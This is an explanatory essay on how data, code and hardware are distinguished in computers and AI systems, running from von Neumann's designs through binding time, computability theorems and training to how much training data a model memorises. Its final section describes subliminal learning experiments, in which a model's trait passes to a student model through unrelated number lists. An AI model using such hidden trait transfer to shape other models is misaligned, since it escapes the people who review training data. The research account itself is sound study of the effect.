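# Training data, code and hardware in AI systems: whether they can be separated, and what self-modification does to the distinction

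## How computers keep programs, data and hardware apart

An AI system such as a chatbot depends on the data it learned from, the code that runs it, and the machines the code runs on. Engineers, lawyers and forecasters all use this division, which is much older than AI. A program, or code, is a set of instructions that determines what a machine does with its input. Data is what a program reads, transforms or stores. Hardware is the physical machine, including anything in it that loading new code or data can't change.

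Programs, data and hardware are easy to tell apart in everyday use. A word processor is a program, a letter typed in it is data, and the laptop is hardware. The owner can edit the letter without changing the word processor, or copy both to another laptop. But the letter and the word processor are both patterns of ones and zeros in the same memory chips, and nothing in the patterns marks one as a program. The separation comes from how the machine uses each pattern and from barriers that engineers have added, most of which have deliberate exceptions.

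### One memory for instructions and numbers

ENIAC, an electronic computer built at the University of Pennsylvania in the 1940s, originally had no memory to spare for programs. Its writable electronic memory held just 200 decimal digits and took up 11,000 of its nearly 18,000 vacuum tubes, according to the historians Haigh, Priestley and Rope in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (2014). Operators programmed it with cables and switches, and setting up and debugging one program could take three weeks.

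John von Neumann's 1945 *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* described a successor to ENIAC that would hold instructions and numbers in a single memory. Historians still dispute how much of the design was von Neumann's and how much came from ENIAC's engineers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly. The reasons for using a single memory were mostly practical. Eckert pointed out in 1946 that the ratio of program to data varies from problem to problem, so a designer who builds two memories has to guess the right size for each, while a single memory lets the user decide how to divide the space.

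Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann developed the idea in *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* (1946). They explained that a special-purpose machine's instructions are part of its structure, while a general-purpose machine needs somewhere to store them. If engineers encode each instruction as a number, one memory can hold both instructions and data, provided the machine can "in some fashion distinguish a number from an order".

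Most computers since then have distinguished instructions from data only by how the processor comes to fetch them. The processor keeps a counter that holds the location of the next instruction, and it carries out whatever it finds there. If the instruction is "add the contents of location 500", the processor fetches whatever is at location 500 and treats it as a number. Then the counter moves on to the next instruction. The same bits can be fetched either way. On the Intel-type processors in most PCs, a byte with the value 144 is the number 144 if a program adds it to something, and the instruction "do nothing" if the counter points to it.

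Von Neumann's 1945 design limited how a program could change instructions in memory. Haigh and colleagues found in the original text that one of the 32 bits in each word of memory marked the word as either an instruction or a number. A program could replace the whole word if it held a number. If the word held an instruction, the program could replace only the part that named a memory location, so it could make an addition use a different number but could not turn the addition into a subtraction. Later designs dropped the marker bit, including the one from von Neumann's own group in Princeton. The usual textbook account, for instance the University of Vermont's *Stored program paradigm* (2025), traces to the 1945 design the idea that programs can modify or generate other programs because they are simply data in memory. This is roughly right about the machines engineers later built but wrong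 about the 1945 report.

Early programs modified themselves because they often had no other way to work. Suppose a program has to add up 100 numbers in memory locations 500 to 599. It carries out the instruction "add the contents of location 500", then adds 1 to the instruction itself, so that it refers to location 501, and runs it again. Burks and colleagues gave the example of looking up values in a table. The position in the table depends on a result that the machine has only just computed, so one instruction has to insert that result into another.

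The Manchester Mark 1, a British computer of 1949, had a tidier method. It used an index register, a small separate store whose contents the machine adds to the location named in an instruction. The program could now leave its instruction alone and increase the number in the register. The result is the same, but the program now changes data at each step instead of code. Other designers widely copied the index register, and programmers came to regard self-modifying code as bad practice because code that changes as it runs is hard to debug.

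The phrase "stored program" dates from about 1949, when an IBM team built an experimental computer around a calculator that already took programs of up to 60 instructions from a plug board. The machine could run either a program wired on the plug board or one held in its electronic memory, and the team called the second kind the stored program to avoid confusion.

### The barriers engineers added

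Some machines keep instructions and data in physically separate memories. Engineers call these Harvard designs, after the Harvard Mark I, a 1940s calculator that read its instructions from punched paper tape and kept its numbers in electromechanical counters. Many of the small chips in household appliances still work this way. One common type stores instructions in 12-bit units and data in 8-bit units, and it numbers the locations in each memory separately, so instruction location zero and data location zero are different places. The main benefit of separate memories is speed, because the chip can fetch an instruction and a number at the same time. Many of these chips still include an operation that writes to the instruction memory, because manufacturers want to be able to update their products.

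Laptops and phones compromise by keeping instructions and data together in one main memory but in separate caches, which are the small, fast memories closest to the processor. Most programmers don't need to know about this separation to write their programs.

Engineers also separate programs from data for security. Suppose a program reserves space for a 100-character name but doesn't check the length of what it receives, and an attacker sends a much longer one. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory with machine instructions and an address that directs the processor to them, so the attacker's data runs as a program. *W^X*, a 2004 slide from the OpenBSD operating system project, attributes many exploitable bugs to memory that is both writable and executable. OpenBSD's remedy, also called W^X (pronounced "write xor execute"), applies to pages, the blocks into which an operating system divides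 memory. A program may write to a page, or the processor may execute instructions from it, but not both at the same time.

In *Kernel W^X Improvements In OpenBSD*, the OpenBSD developer Mike Larkin (2015) described applying the rule to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Instructions could be read and executed, constants could only be read, and other data could be read and written. Until then, every part of the kernel had been executable, including data. After Larkin corrected the permissions for 64-bit PCs, he found no OpenBSD code that broke the rule, which suggests that the kernel's programmers had already been keeping code and data apart without being forced to. Enforcement depends on hardware, however, and the operating system could not enforce the rule page by page on older 32-bit PC processors because they could not mark a page as non-executable.

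The rule also does not cover the many programs that never run directly on the processor. These are carried out by an interpreter, which is a program or machine that reads another program as its input and does what it specifies. A Python script, for example, can sit in a page marked as data while the interpreter carries it out. The processor executes only the interpreter's code directly. Page permissions therefore record what the processor may execute, which is only part of what determines the computer's behaviour.

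Version control also keeps code and data apart, but it relies on programmers' habits rather than on the machine. Programs such as Git record every change to a project's source code (the text that programmers write), along with its author and date. A typical company reviews and tests each change before releasing it. Customer records sit in a database and change all day without this kind of review. In practice, such a company treats whatever goes through review as code, so a settings file may count as either code or data.

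### Programs that still write programs

None of these barriers could be complete, because computers routinely need to turn data into programs. An app arrives over the network as data. The operating system copies it into memory and then has the processor execute it. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine instructions, so its output is another program. Haigh and colleagues note that the lasting use of code modification was in this sort of systems software.

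Some systems software goes further and edits itself while running. The kernel of the Linux operating system contains many optional features that are almost always off, and checking each time whether a feature is on would waste time. So the programmers put a "do nothing" instruction where the check would go. When an administrator turns the feature on, the kernel overwrites this instruction with a jump to the feature's code. The Linux kernel documentation's *Static Keys* page warns that other work has to wait on locks during this patching. The kernel developers say that changing the setting is slow but using it is "basically 'free'". A comment in the kernel source calls the technique "self-modifying code".

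Just-in-time compilers are the exception that most people use daily. When a web page contains a script, a just-in-time compiler in the browser translates it into machine instructions while the page is open, so that the processor can execute them directly instead of going through a slower interpreter. The browser has to write instructions into memory and then run them, which is what an attacker would also want to do. Apple permits this in apps that use its strictest protections, but the app must declare that it needs to compile code this way, and it gets a single region of memory for the purpose. To add instructions, the app calls a system function, which first checks that the routine doing the writing is on an approved list. The function then makes the region writable and non-executable, lets the routine write, and makes the region executable and non-writable again. Before running the new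 instructions, the app has to clear the old contents of the instruction cache, because on Apple's chips that cache does not automatically pick up changes made through the data cache.

The same region of memory therefore holds data at one moment and code at the next, and "writable or executable, but not both" remains true throughout. OpenBSD also allowed for such cases. Its founder, Theo de Raadt (2003), described the rule in *Re: Buffer overflow prevention* as the default until a process asks for memory with both permissions. Not every project has settled on using a just-in-time compiler. The Python developers observe that Ruby, PHP and JavaScript already get large speed gains from theirs. Python's own was still experimental and off by default in mid-2026, when, according to Real Python's *Python News July 2026* (2026), the language's Steering Council froze new features for it pending formal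 approval. The council found that it lacked a security review, among other things.

### A 20% tax and three ways to fix the rate

Suppose a shop has to add 20% tax to its prices. A programmer could write a program that takes the price and the tax rate as inputs, so the clerk types 50 and 20% and gets 60. The programmer could instead write the rate into the source code as a constant, or an engineer could build a circuit that divides the price by five and adds the result to the price. In either case, the clerk enters only 50 and still gets 60.

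All three designs produce the same output, but they differ in what has to change when the government raises the tax to 22%. If the rate is an input, the clerk types a different number at the next sale. If it is a constant in the source code, a programmer has to edit the line, test the program, compile it and install the new version on every till. If it is wired into the circuit, nothing sent to the till can change it, and the shop has to buy new hardware.

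The three designs differ in when the rate becomes fixed, which computer scientists call the binding time of the choice. An input is bound at the sale, a constant when the programmer writes and compiles the code, and a circuit at the factory. Many other designs fall between these. The program could read the rate from a settings file each morning, or it could use the Linux patching technique to bind the rate whenever the manager flipped a switch.

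Early binding usually buys speed or simplicity at the price of flexibility. Burks and colleagues faced this choice with multiplication, which they could wire into the machine or leave to programmers as a series of additions. Wiring it in made the machine faster and more expensive. A just-in-time compiler can even change the binding time while a program runs. If the clerk has typed 20% ten thousand times in a row, the compiler may generate fast instructions with 20% built in, plus a check that returns to the general version if another rate turns up. (This trade between program and input is quite general, and a theorem proves that it is always possible.)

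Binding time is a property of a particular choice, not of a whole machine. In the version where the clerk types the rate, the rate binds late, but the programmer fixed the rule "multiply the price by one plus the rate" when writing it, and the circuits that do the multiplying were fixed at the factory. The tax calculation as a whole therefore doesn't fit neatly into data, code or hardware, though we can say when the rate became fixed.

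It also matters who can change the choice. *Defining AI-Native Systems*, by the computer scientist Cheng Tan, sorts a system's decisions by binding time into five levels: its purpose, its design, its implementation, its policy (such as thresholds and timeouts) and its decisions while running. A design choice may bind once in several months, while running decisions can bind millions of times a second. Tan also distinguishes making a decision from having the authority to change whatever makes it. A small trained model might choose which items to drop from a fast memory thousands of times a second without being able to change its own weights. A human installs it, notices when it gets worse and retrains it. Similarly, the shop's till applies the tax at every sale but can't change the rate.

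### The parts of an AI system

Most AI systems today are built around a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations containing many adjustable numbers. The table lists the main parts of such a system, when each usually becomes fixed, and who usually changes it.

| Part | What it is | When it becomes fixed | Who normally changes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | The text, images and other examples that the system learns from | When it enters a training run | The developer's data teams |
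| Training code | The program that adjusts the network to fit the data | At the start of a run, apart from repairs along the way | The developer's researchers and engineers |
| Architecture | The fixed pattern of calculations into which the weights are inserted | Before training begins | The developer's researchers, usually for a new model |
| Weights | The numbers that training sets and that determine the network's behaviour | When training ends | The developer, by training further |
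| Inference code | The program that loads the weights and calculates each answer | At each software release | Engineers at the company running the model |
| Scaffold | The ordinary code, prompts and tools around a model that let it act as an agent | At each release, or when a task starts | Product developers and some users |
| Context | The text or other input the model has before it while it produces an answer | During each request | Users, the scaffold and the model's own output |
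| Hardware | The chips and the machines that contain them | When the factory makes them | Chip designers and manufacturers; the operator can only buy or rent others |

Developers choose the data and write the training code, but the training process normally sets the individual weights. To change a model's behaviour by changing its weights, they adjust the data or the code and train again. They can replace the inference code much more freely, and can often move the same weights to a different kind of chip.

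Training data and context are usually classed as data, and chips as hardware. Training code, inference code and the scaffold count as code, as does the architecture, because engineers write it as part of a program. Several of the eight parts don't fit this scheme well, and weights fit it worst. Developers store weights as large files of numbers, usually outside the version control system that holds the code, and the computer loads them into memory to be read, not executed. By every barrier described above, they are data. Yet two models with the same architecture can run on identical inference code, and one can be good at translating Finnish and the other at writing software solely because their weights differ. Under the definition of a program as what determines what a machine does with its input, weights look a good deal like code.

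Tan puts the weights of a running model at the policy level, alongside thresholds and timeouts. This seems fair for a small model that manages a cache, where ordinary code determines nearly everything else the system does, but less apt for a chatbot, whose weights determine most of what it can do.

Context is also hard to classify, because a request to translate a letter and the letter itself reach the model as one stream of text. Developers can add markers showing where each piece came from, but the hardware enforces nothing like von Neumann's flag bit, and a sentence in the letter may read like an instruction. The scaffold mixes the categories too, since it contains plain-English prompts that programmers review and release like code and that the model receives as context. Architecture is written as code, but its binding time is closer to that of a circuit. An engineer can edit the line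 that sets the number of layers in a few seconds, but the existing weights will then usually no longer fit.

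## Why the dividing line depends on the level of description

The clerk can type in a tax rate, a programmer can compile it in or an engineer can wire it in, and the prices come out the same. Mathematicians have proved far more generally that any input can become part of a program, any program can become an input, and hardware can incorporate either. These proofs support the claim that whether something counts as data or code depends on the level at which someone describes the system. They do not establish that the division between data, code and hardware is arbitrary, and they do not account for the resources needed to move something from one category to another.

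### Programs as input

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that moves along a paper tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. It follows a fixed table of rules, each giving the response to one situation, such as "in state 4, if the symbol is 1, write a 0, move left and go to state 7". Adding and sorting need different tables, so every job seems to need its own machine.

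Turing showed that a single machine can imitate any other Turing machine. The tape of this universal machine, U, starts with the other machine's rule table, written as a string of symbols, p, beside that machine's input, x. U records on the tape the state the imitated machine would be in and the symbol it would be reading. It searches p for the rule that covers this situation, makes the change to x that the rule specifies, updates the record and searches again. If U finishes, the tape holds whatever the imitated machine would have produced. This result is usually written U(p, x).

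U's table never changes. U only reads p, so p is data if data is what a program reads. But p also determines what happens to x, which makes it a program. Both descriptions are correct because the first is about how p relates to U and the second is about how p relates to x.

A system can have several of these levels. A Python script is data for the Python interpreter, which is itself a program that the processor runs. Many processors use a smaller program called microcode to carry out some instructions, and the manufacturer can update it after selling the chip. Chip designers also simulate a new processor before it is made, and at that stage what a Python programmer would treat as hardware is a file on the designer's computer.

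### Moving an input into the program

The American logician Stephen Kleene proved that the boundary between a program and its input can always move. There is a procedure, s, that takes any program p with two inputs, together with a value a for the first input, and produces a new program that needs only the second. For every x,

U(s(p, a), x) = U(p, a, x)

and if one side runs forever, so does the other. This is the s-m-n theorem, named after the general version, in which the procedure fixes m inputs and leaves n others open.

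A program called power takes n and x and computes x to the power n. It starts with 1 and multiplies by x, n times, counting the rounds. To specialise it to n = 3, the procedure s can write a new program that says "set n to 3, then run power". This is enough to prove the theorem, and it works even for programs that never finish, since s doesn't have to run them. But the new program still counts to three every time it runs.

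A partial evaluator is a program that does this job better by carrying out in advance every step that depends only on the known input. The test "have there been three rounds yet?" doesn't depend on x, so the evaluator can do all the counting itself. This leaves x × x × x, with no loop, counter or n.

Kleene's theorem also applies if we fix x = 3 and leave n open. But the number of rounds then depends on n, so the evaluator has to keep the loop, and the specialised program is hardly different from the original. The theorem guarantees that a specialised program exists, but not that it is any faster.

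An interpreter also has two inputs, a program and that program's own input. In 1971 the computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura pointed out what happens if a partial evaluator fixes the program. For example, a toy language might have two commands, M for "multiply the result by x" and A for "add 1 to the result". Its interpreter starts with a result of 1, then reads each letter in turn, checks whether it is M or A, and does the operation. Given the program MMM and x = 2, it returns 8.

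When the evaluator specialises this interpreter to MMM, it can do the reading and checking in advance, because they depend only on the letters. This again leaves x × x × x, now in the language the interpreter was written in, without the letters or the interpreter's loop. A compiler for the toy language would have produced the same thing, so specialising an interpreter to a program compiles the program. This is known as the first Futamura projection. An engineer could go further and connect two multiplying circuits to compute x³ without instructions, much as some chips have a trained model wired in.

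### How much information each part holds

Kleene's and Futamura's results are about what a system computes, and a similar result is about where its information is stored. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly need a program about as long as the list of tosses.

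The length of a program depends on the language, so the definition needs a reference machine. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each found in the 1960s that this choice matters only up to a point. If K(x) is the complexity of x on the universal machine U, and K′(x) its complexity on another universal machine V, then

|K(x) − K′(x)| ≤ c

where c depends on the two machines but is the same for every x. To prove it, write an interpreter for V in U's language and put it in front of the shortest V program for x. U will then print x, so K(x) is at most K′(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. This is the invariance theorem.

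The constant can be enormous. Suppose V prints a particular book whenever a program starts with a 1, and when a program starts with a 0, V drops the 0 and runs the rest as U would. On V the book has a complexity of one bit, and every other text has a complexity at most one bit higher than on U. The book is now stored in the machine, so any interpreter for V written in U's language has to include it. The choice between U and V hardly affects the measured complexity of a library of a billion books, but it determines the measured complexity of that one book.

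Statisticians use the same accounting to separate the pattern in a dataset D from everything else. They describe the data in two parts, a model M and whatever else is needed to recover the data from it, with total length L(M) + L(D given M). In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed choosing the model that minimizes this total, a rule called minimum description length.

Suppose D is 1,000 tosses of a bent coin, of which 900 came up heads. Stating the share of heads to the nearest thousandth takes about 10 bits. A code based on that share gives common outcomes short descriptions and needs about 0.469 bits per toss.

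| Model | L(M), bits | L(D given M), bits | Total, bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fair coin | About 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A coin that lands heads 90% of the time | 10 | 469 | 479 |
| The full list of tosses | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The fair-coin model and the full list have the same total, although the fair-coin model puts all the information in the remainder and the full list puts all of it in the model. The tosses are compatible with both, so in this sense the split is a choice. An engineer could also choose to build the 90% figure into the machine that unpacks the message, which shortens the message by 10 bits and moves that information into hardware.

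But the choice is limited. Once someone has settled on an unpacking machine and a list of allowed models, and wants the shortest total, the 90% model gives it because the coin is bent. It is also the only one of the three that helps much in guessing toss 1,001. Someone still has to choose the list of allowed models, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so none can reliably find the best model among all possible ones.

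### Costs that the theorems ignore

None of these equations contains a term for time, energy or memory. In principle, a table of answers can replace any calculation on numbers of limited size. A table of the cubes of the whole numbers from 0 to 255 has 256 entries and fits on the cheapest chip. A table for multiplying any two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ entries and, at 8 bytes each, would take up about 150 billion gigabytes, while a circuit smaller than a grain of sand can do the same multiplication. Interpreters are slow for a related reason. They spend much of their time determining which operation to perform next, so a loop in Python often takes tens of times longer than the same loop in a compiled language.

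The equations also describe only outputs. Code can take over what hardware calculates, but not its speed or capacity. Simulating a faster computer doesn't produce answers any faster, and the simulated memory has to fit into real memory. However many interpreters are stacked on top of one another, the bottom one has to be a physical device that runs without another interpreter.

Finally, the equality in Kleene's theorem holds for every value of x but only one value of the fixed input. The program x × x × x gives the same results as power when the exponent is 3, but it can't compute a fourth power. The two programs therefore differ in binding time, or when the exponent is fixed, as the shop's three designs did.

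I would therefore not read the theorems as showing that the division is idle.

 

### Whether software and hardware differ in kind

Philosophers have argued about the line between software and hardware since the 1970s. James Moor proposed in 1978 that, for a given person and computer, the software is the programs whose instructions that person can change, and the hardware is the rest of the system. A tax rate in the source code of a shop's program is therefore software to the programmer, who can change it, but hardware to the clerk, who can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* explains that Moor considered the distinction useful in practice but denied that it separates two basic kinds of thing. Every program has some physical form, even if only ink on paper, and what one professional calls software another may call hardware.

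Awkwardly, this definition lets things switch category while the machine stays the same. If the programmer loses the password, the tax rate becomes hardware. Moor could reply that "hardware" is a relational word, like "nearby". That seems to me a sound defence of the definition, but a contract or regulation using the word would then have to name the person, and probably a budget too, since almost anyone with enough money can have a chip replaced.

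Suber (1988) argued in *What is Software?* that software is pattern, meaning any definite structure. For any finite pattern, however random, a clever enough person could devise a language and a machine that would run it as an interesting program. Suber's examples include a dirty ashtray and the arrangement of trees in the Yukon. On this definition, hardware is also software because it has a structure, "but only because everything is".

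Suber still distinguished between software and data, as roles that a pattern can play. Suppose one sheet of paper has directions for copying a page, another has directions for shredding a page, and a stranger is told to apply the top sheet to the bottom one. The top sheet acts as the program, and swapping the sheets changes which one that is without changing what is written on either. Similarly, if a disk holds two editing programs that could each erase the other, the one that is running has control, and nothing in the other's code can protect it unless the running program allows it.

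In *Software is an Abstract Artifact*, Irmak objects that something can have a pattern without being one, as clouds do. Irmak also finds Suber's definition too broad, since it puts Microsoft Word and the skin of a coral snake in the same category. Suber partly answers the second objection by granting that some patterns are much closer to running than others. The one-bit book suggests a more damaging objection. To make an ashtray calculate sales tax, the designer has to put the tax rule into the language that interprets the ash, so the ash contributes almost nothing. Everything can be software in Suber's sense, but often only because the interpreter already contains the rules the program is supposed to supply.

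Duncan (2017) argues that programs and hardware differ in kind. A program, on this view, is a specification written as instructions in a programming language and recorded in something designed for a machine to read. Hardware is an artifact whose functions help produce the result of a calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duncan stresses that a program specifies what the machine should do, so a machine that departs from it is malfunctioning. Intel's Pentium processor had such a fault in 1994. It got some divisions wrong because entries were missing from a table built into the chip. Programs that used those divisions were correct, and Intel offered to replace the chips.

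The theorems are compatible with this distinction. A circuit that cubes numbers and a program that cubes numbers compute the same function, but one is a device and the other is a set of instructions for a device. However, the distinction doesn't determine whether a given function belongs in hardware or software. Intel's designers could have left division to a program, and then the same missing entries would have been a software bug. Duncan's definition is also little help in separating programs from data, because it is about programs and hardware.

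There may also be more than one such boundary in a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account by Giuseppe Primiero with six levels: intention, specification, algorithm, high-level code, machine code and physical execution. Raymond Turner adds that each level specifies the one below it and implements the one above. Machine code, for instance, implements the programmer's source code and specifies what the chip should do. Duncan's difference between a specification and the thing that meets it is then real at every boundary, but where the line between software and hardware falls depends on which boundary someone has in mind.

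Abbott (2019), in *The Bit (and Three Other Abstractions)*, singles out the boundary at which hardware physically implements the bit, sequence, state and state transition, and software relies on them. People can start treating voltages as symbols at this level. Designers can still choose to cube a number with a circuit or with a program, since both work with bits.

### Bennett's charge of computational dualism

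*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) argues that the division between software and hardware has misled AI researchers. On Bennett's account, software is only a configuration of hardware. Let f₁ be a program, f₂ the interpreter that runs it and f₃ the world in which it succeeds or fails. The program's performance is f₃(f₂(f₁)), and a claim about how intelligent f₁ is by itself has no definite meaning. Bennett calls the mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes's view that an immaterial mind steers a physical body.

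The main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. A program's length depends on the reference machine that runs it. Bennett accepts that the invariance theorem limits the effect of this dependence on pure prediction, because changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant, but this limit does not hold for an agent that acts.

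Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed why in 2015. They constructed reference machines on which the shortest programs describe worlds where any departure from some routine means zero reward forever. AIXI then sticks to the routine, however poor it is, and never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake. A predictor can't get trapped like this, because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed. The choice of reference machine also affects a well-known measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Hutter, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. According to *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), any software agent can come out as optimal with the right reference machine.

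The strongest reply is that AIXI's reference machine is a measure of simplicity, not the computer AIXI runs on. A programmer could write that measure into f₁, and it would stay the same if the program moved to another processor. Bennett admits that the notation is informal, and the result about AIXI doesn't show that an ordinary program becomes more or less intelligent when it runs on a different computer. Manufacturers also build processors to published standards so that the same program gives the same results on all of them, which makes f₂ nearly constant in practice. Bennett's argument still supports a more modest but important point, which is that a processor's speed can affect what a program is able to do. A program that needs an hour to choose each turn of the steering wheel can't drive a car, but it might be able to on a fast enough chip.

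Bennett instead drops the division and describes a system purely by its inputs and outputs. The description uses a finite vocabulary of facts, such as those that can be true of one particular computer. A policy is a statement in this vocabulary that limits which outputs are allowed. Bennett proposes that a learner should choose the "weakest" policy that fits its examples, rather than the simplest. The weakest policy is the one compatible with the largest number of further statements. Unlike simplicity, which depends on how a policy is written down, weakness depends on what the policy permits. Bennett proves that choosing the weakest policy is the most efficient way to learn if all tasks are equally likely, and concludes that advanced AI will be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed. But the proof holds for a fixed vocabulary, and a different vocabulary can change how many statements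 a policy is compatible with. The choice of policy therefore depends on the vocabulary instead of an interpreter, although Bennett says so openly.

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, reads Bennett's interpreter as the part of a system that an update leaves unchanged. Perrier represents the update as an operation U (unrelated to Turing's machine) and looks for operations Y that give the same result whether applied before or after U (UY = YU). If Y picks out the states with a certain property, this condition means that the update never gives the system that property or takes it away. A program that rewrites only Python scripts, for example, keeps the property "runs on this version of the interpreter". If the program also rewrites the interpreter, that property can change, and the fixed part has to be something lower down, such as the processor.

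## How training turns data into a working program

A partial evaluator builds an input into a program by following a rule that someone has already written. When nobody has written such a rule, training can build data into a program by searching for numbers that reproduce examples of right answers. Those numbers then have to work on inputs that weren't among the examples.

### A training step with one weight

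Suppose the shop's programmer doesn't know the tax rate, but has a receipt that shows a price of 1 and a total of 1.2. The programmer writes the formula

total = w × price

and leaves w, the model's only weight, at 0. The formula is the architecture and the receipt is the training data.

The training code uses a loss to measure how wrong the model is. Here the loss is half the squared error, ½(w × price − total)². The gradient is how fast the loss rises as w increases, which is (w × price − total) × price. At each step the training code multiplies the gradient by a step size, here 0.5, and subtracts the result from w. The price is 1, so the prediction always equals w.

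| Step | Prediction | Error | Change in w | New w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | −1.2 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | +0.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.3 | +0.15 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.05 | −0.15 | +0.075 | 1.125 |

Each step halves the error, and after ten steps w is about 1.199. The clerk can now enter 50 and get almost exactly 60, although no receipt for 50 was in the data. The weight does the same job as a constant a programmer could have typed into the source code, but training derived it from a receipt. If the government raises the tax to 22%, the shop can train on new receipts until w reaches 1.22, without editing the formula.

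The code still limits what training can learn from the data. If the law also added a fixed charge to every sale, no value of w would fit, because the formula has no term for the charge. The step size matters too. With a single receipt for 50 and 60, a step size of 0.5 would move w from 0 to 1,500 in one step, and later steps would move it even further from 1.2.

Developers train language models in much the same way, but with billions of weights. They split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Backpropagation calculates the gradient for every weight at once. One sentence therefore changes a large share of the weights by tiny amounts, and each weight ends up as the sum of changes from a huge number of sentences.

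This mixing is hard to undo. Suppose the shop has ten receipts for a price of 1, nine with a total of 1.2 and one misprint with a total of 1.5. If every step uses the average error over all ten, w settles at 1.23, and it stays there if the misprinted receipt is thrown away afterwards. The programmer can calculate the misprint's effect on a single weight and subtract it, but with billions of weights, the only sure way to remove the effect is to train again without the misprint.

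### Weights as software and as a data file

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, argued in a 2017 essay that weights are a new kind of software (summarised in Boykis, 2017, *Data ex machina*). In "Software 1.0", a programmer writes explicit instructions. In "Software 2.0", people specify what the program should do, for instance with a set of inputs and correct outputs, and a computer searches for weights that produce that behaviour. Notes on a later Karpathy lecture, Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), divide the remaining human work between people who label data and people who maintain the tools for handling it. According to Trencseni's *Karpathy* (2025), Tesla replaced hand-written rules with networks that process camera images.

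The opposing view is that a trained model is a data file with a short program that reads it. The inference code for a basic language model can fit in a few hundred lines. This code does the same multiplications and additions in the same order whatever the weights are, whereas the instructions in an ordinary program determine what the processor does next. Engineers can also replace the weights file without changing the code, as a shop can load a new price list.

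Both views are consistent with the same facts, and a system can be built to fit both at once. In *Neurocoder*, Le and Venkatesh (2020) called a network's weights its "Neural Program" and stored pieces of such programs in a memory. For each input, a controller fetched some of the pieces and assembled weights from them. The controller handled the weights as data, and the assembled weights then served as the program that processed the input. Similarly, a universal Turing machine reads a rule table from its tape as data and runs it as a program on the rest of the tape.

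Which view is more useful depends on the job. A new weights file can change almost anything a chatbot does, so it needs the same testing as a new software release. When something needs fixing, a programmer who finds the wrong tax rate in source code can change that line and predict the result, while in a large network usually no single weight corresponds to a rule, so developers change the training examples and train again.

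### How much of the training data survives

A large model's weights can't hold everything it trained on. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose 8 billion weights take up about 32 gigabytes and whose training text takes up about 7,000. The weights might still hold some of the text word for word, and the paper presents a way to measure how much.

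By their definition, a model has memorised a text to the extent that having the model lets someone describe the text in fewer bits. They then subtract the reduction that a good general model could also have provided, because a model that gives the right value for 2 to the power 100 may have memorised the answer or may just be doing arithmetic.

The researchers used data with no patterns to learn so that they could measure the most a model can memorise. They trained small models, with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so a sequence takes 704. If a trained model makes a shorter description possible, it must have stored information about that sequence. As the researchers added sequences, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the number of bits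 used to store each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. If the same rate applied to the 8-billion-weight model, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or a two-thousandth of the size of its training text.

Estimates of this rate vary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, which came from made-up facts instead of random tokens. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the random-data method with a different family of small models and got about 0.8. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behavior while its original weights stay the same. One adapter stored 2 bits per weight, and its real capacity may be higher. At any of these rates, a model can't store all of its training data, but it has room for a great many songs.

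Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text, after carefully removing duplicates. When the dataset was tiny, they could give a model the first 32 tokens of any training passage and get the rest back exactly. As the dataset grew, this worked less often, until it worked no better on training passages than on unseen ones, which showed that the correct completions came from the text being predictable rather than memorized. The accuracy of tests for whether a given passage had been in the training data also fell towards chance.

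These results are about passages that occur only once in the training data. The lyrics of a hit song appear on many web pages, so unless developers remove the duplicates, training repeatedly adjusts the model towards the same words. A model may therefore store all of a well-known chorus even if it retains almost nothing of the average web page.

### Traits that travel through unrelated data

Training data can also change a model in ways that nobody would expect from reading it. Cloud and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe how the experiment works:

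1. The researchers give one model, the teacher, a standing instruction such as "You love owls."
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers such as 192, 437, 362, and they discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They take a second copy of the same starting model, the student, and fine-tune it (train it further) on the number lists, without the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

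Cloud and colleagues found that this failed when teacher and student had different starting models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' theory. Under suitable conditions, a student that starts from the same weights as the teacher and trains to imitate the teacher's output moves in the teacher's direction, even if the output has nothing to do with the trait.

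A toy model shows why a shared starting point would matter. Suppose one weight, h, starts at 1 and determines two outputs, a number score of 2h and an owl score of 3h. Raising h to 1.5 in the teacher raises its number score from 2 to 3 and its owl score from 3 to 4.5. A student with the same starting point, trained only to match the teacher's number score, also ends up with h at 1.5, so its owl score rises to 4.5 too. In a student with a different starting point, the owl score might be −3h, and the same training would lower it.

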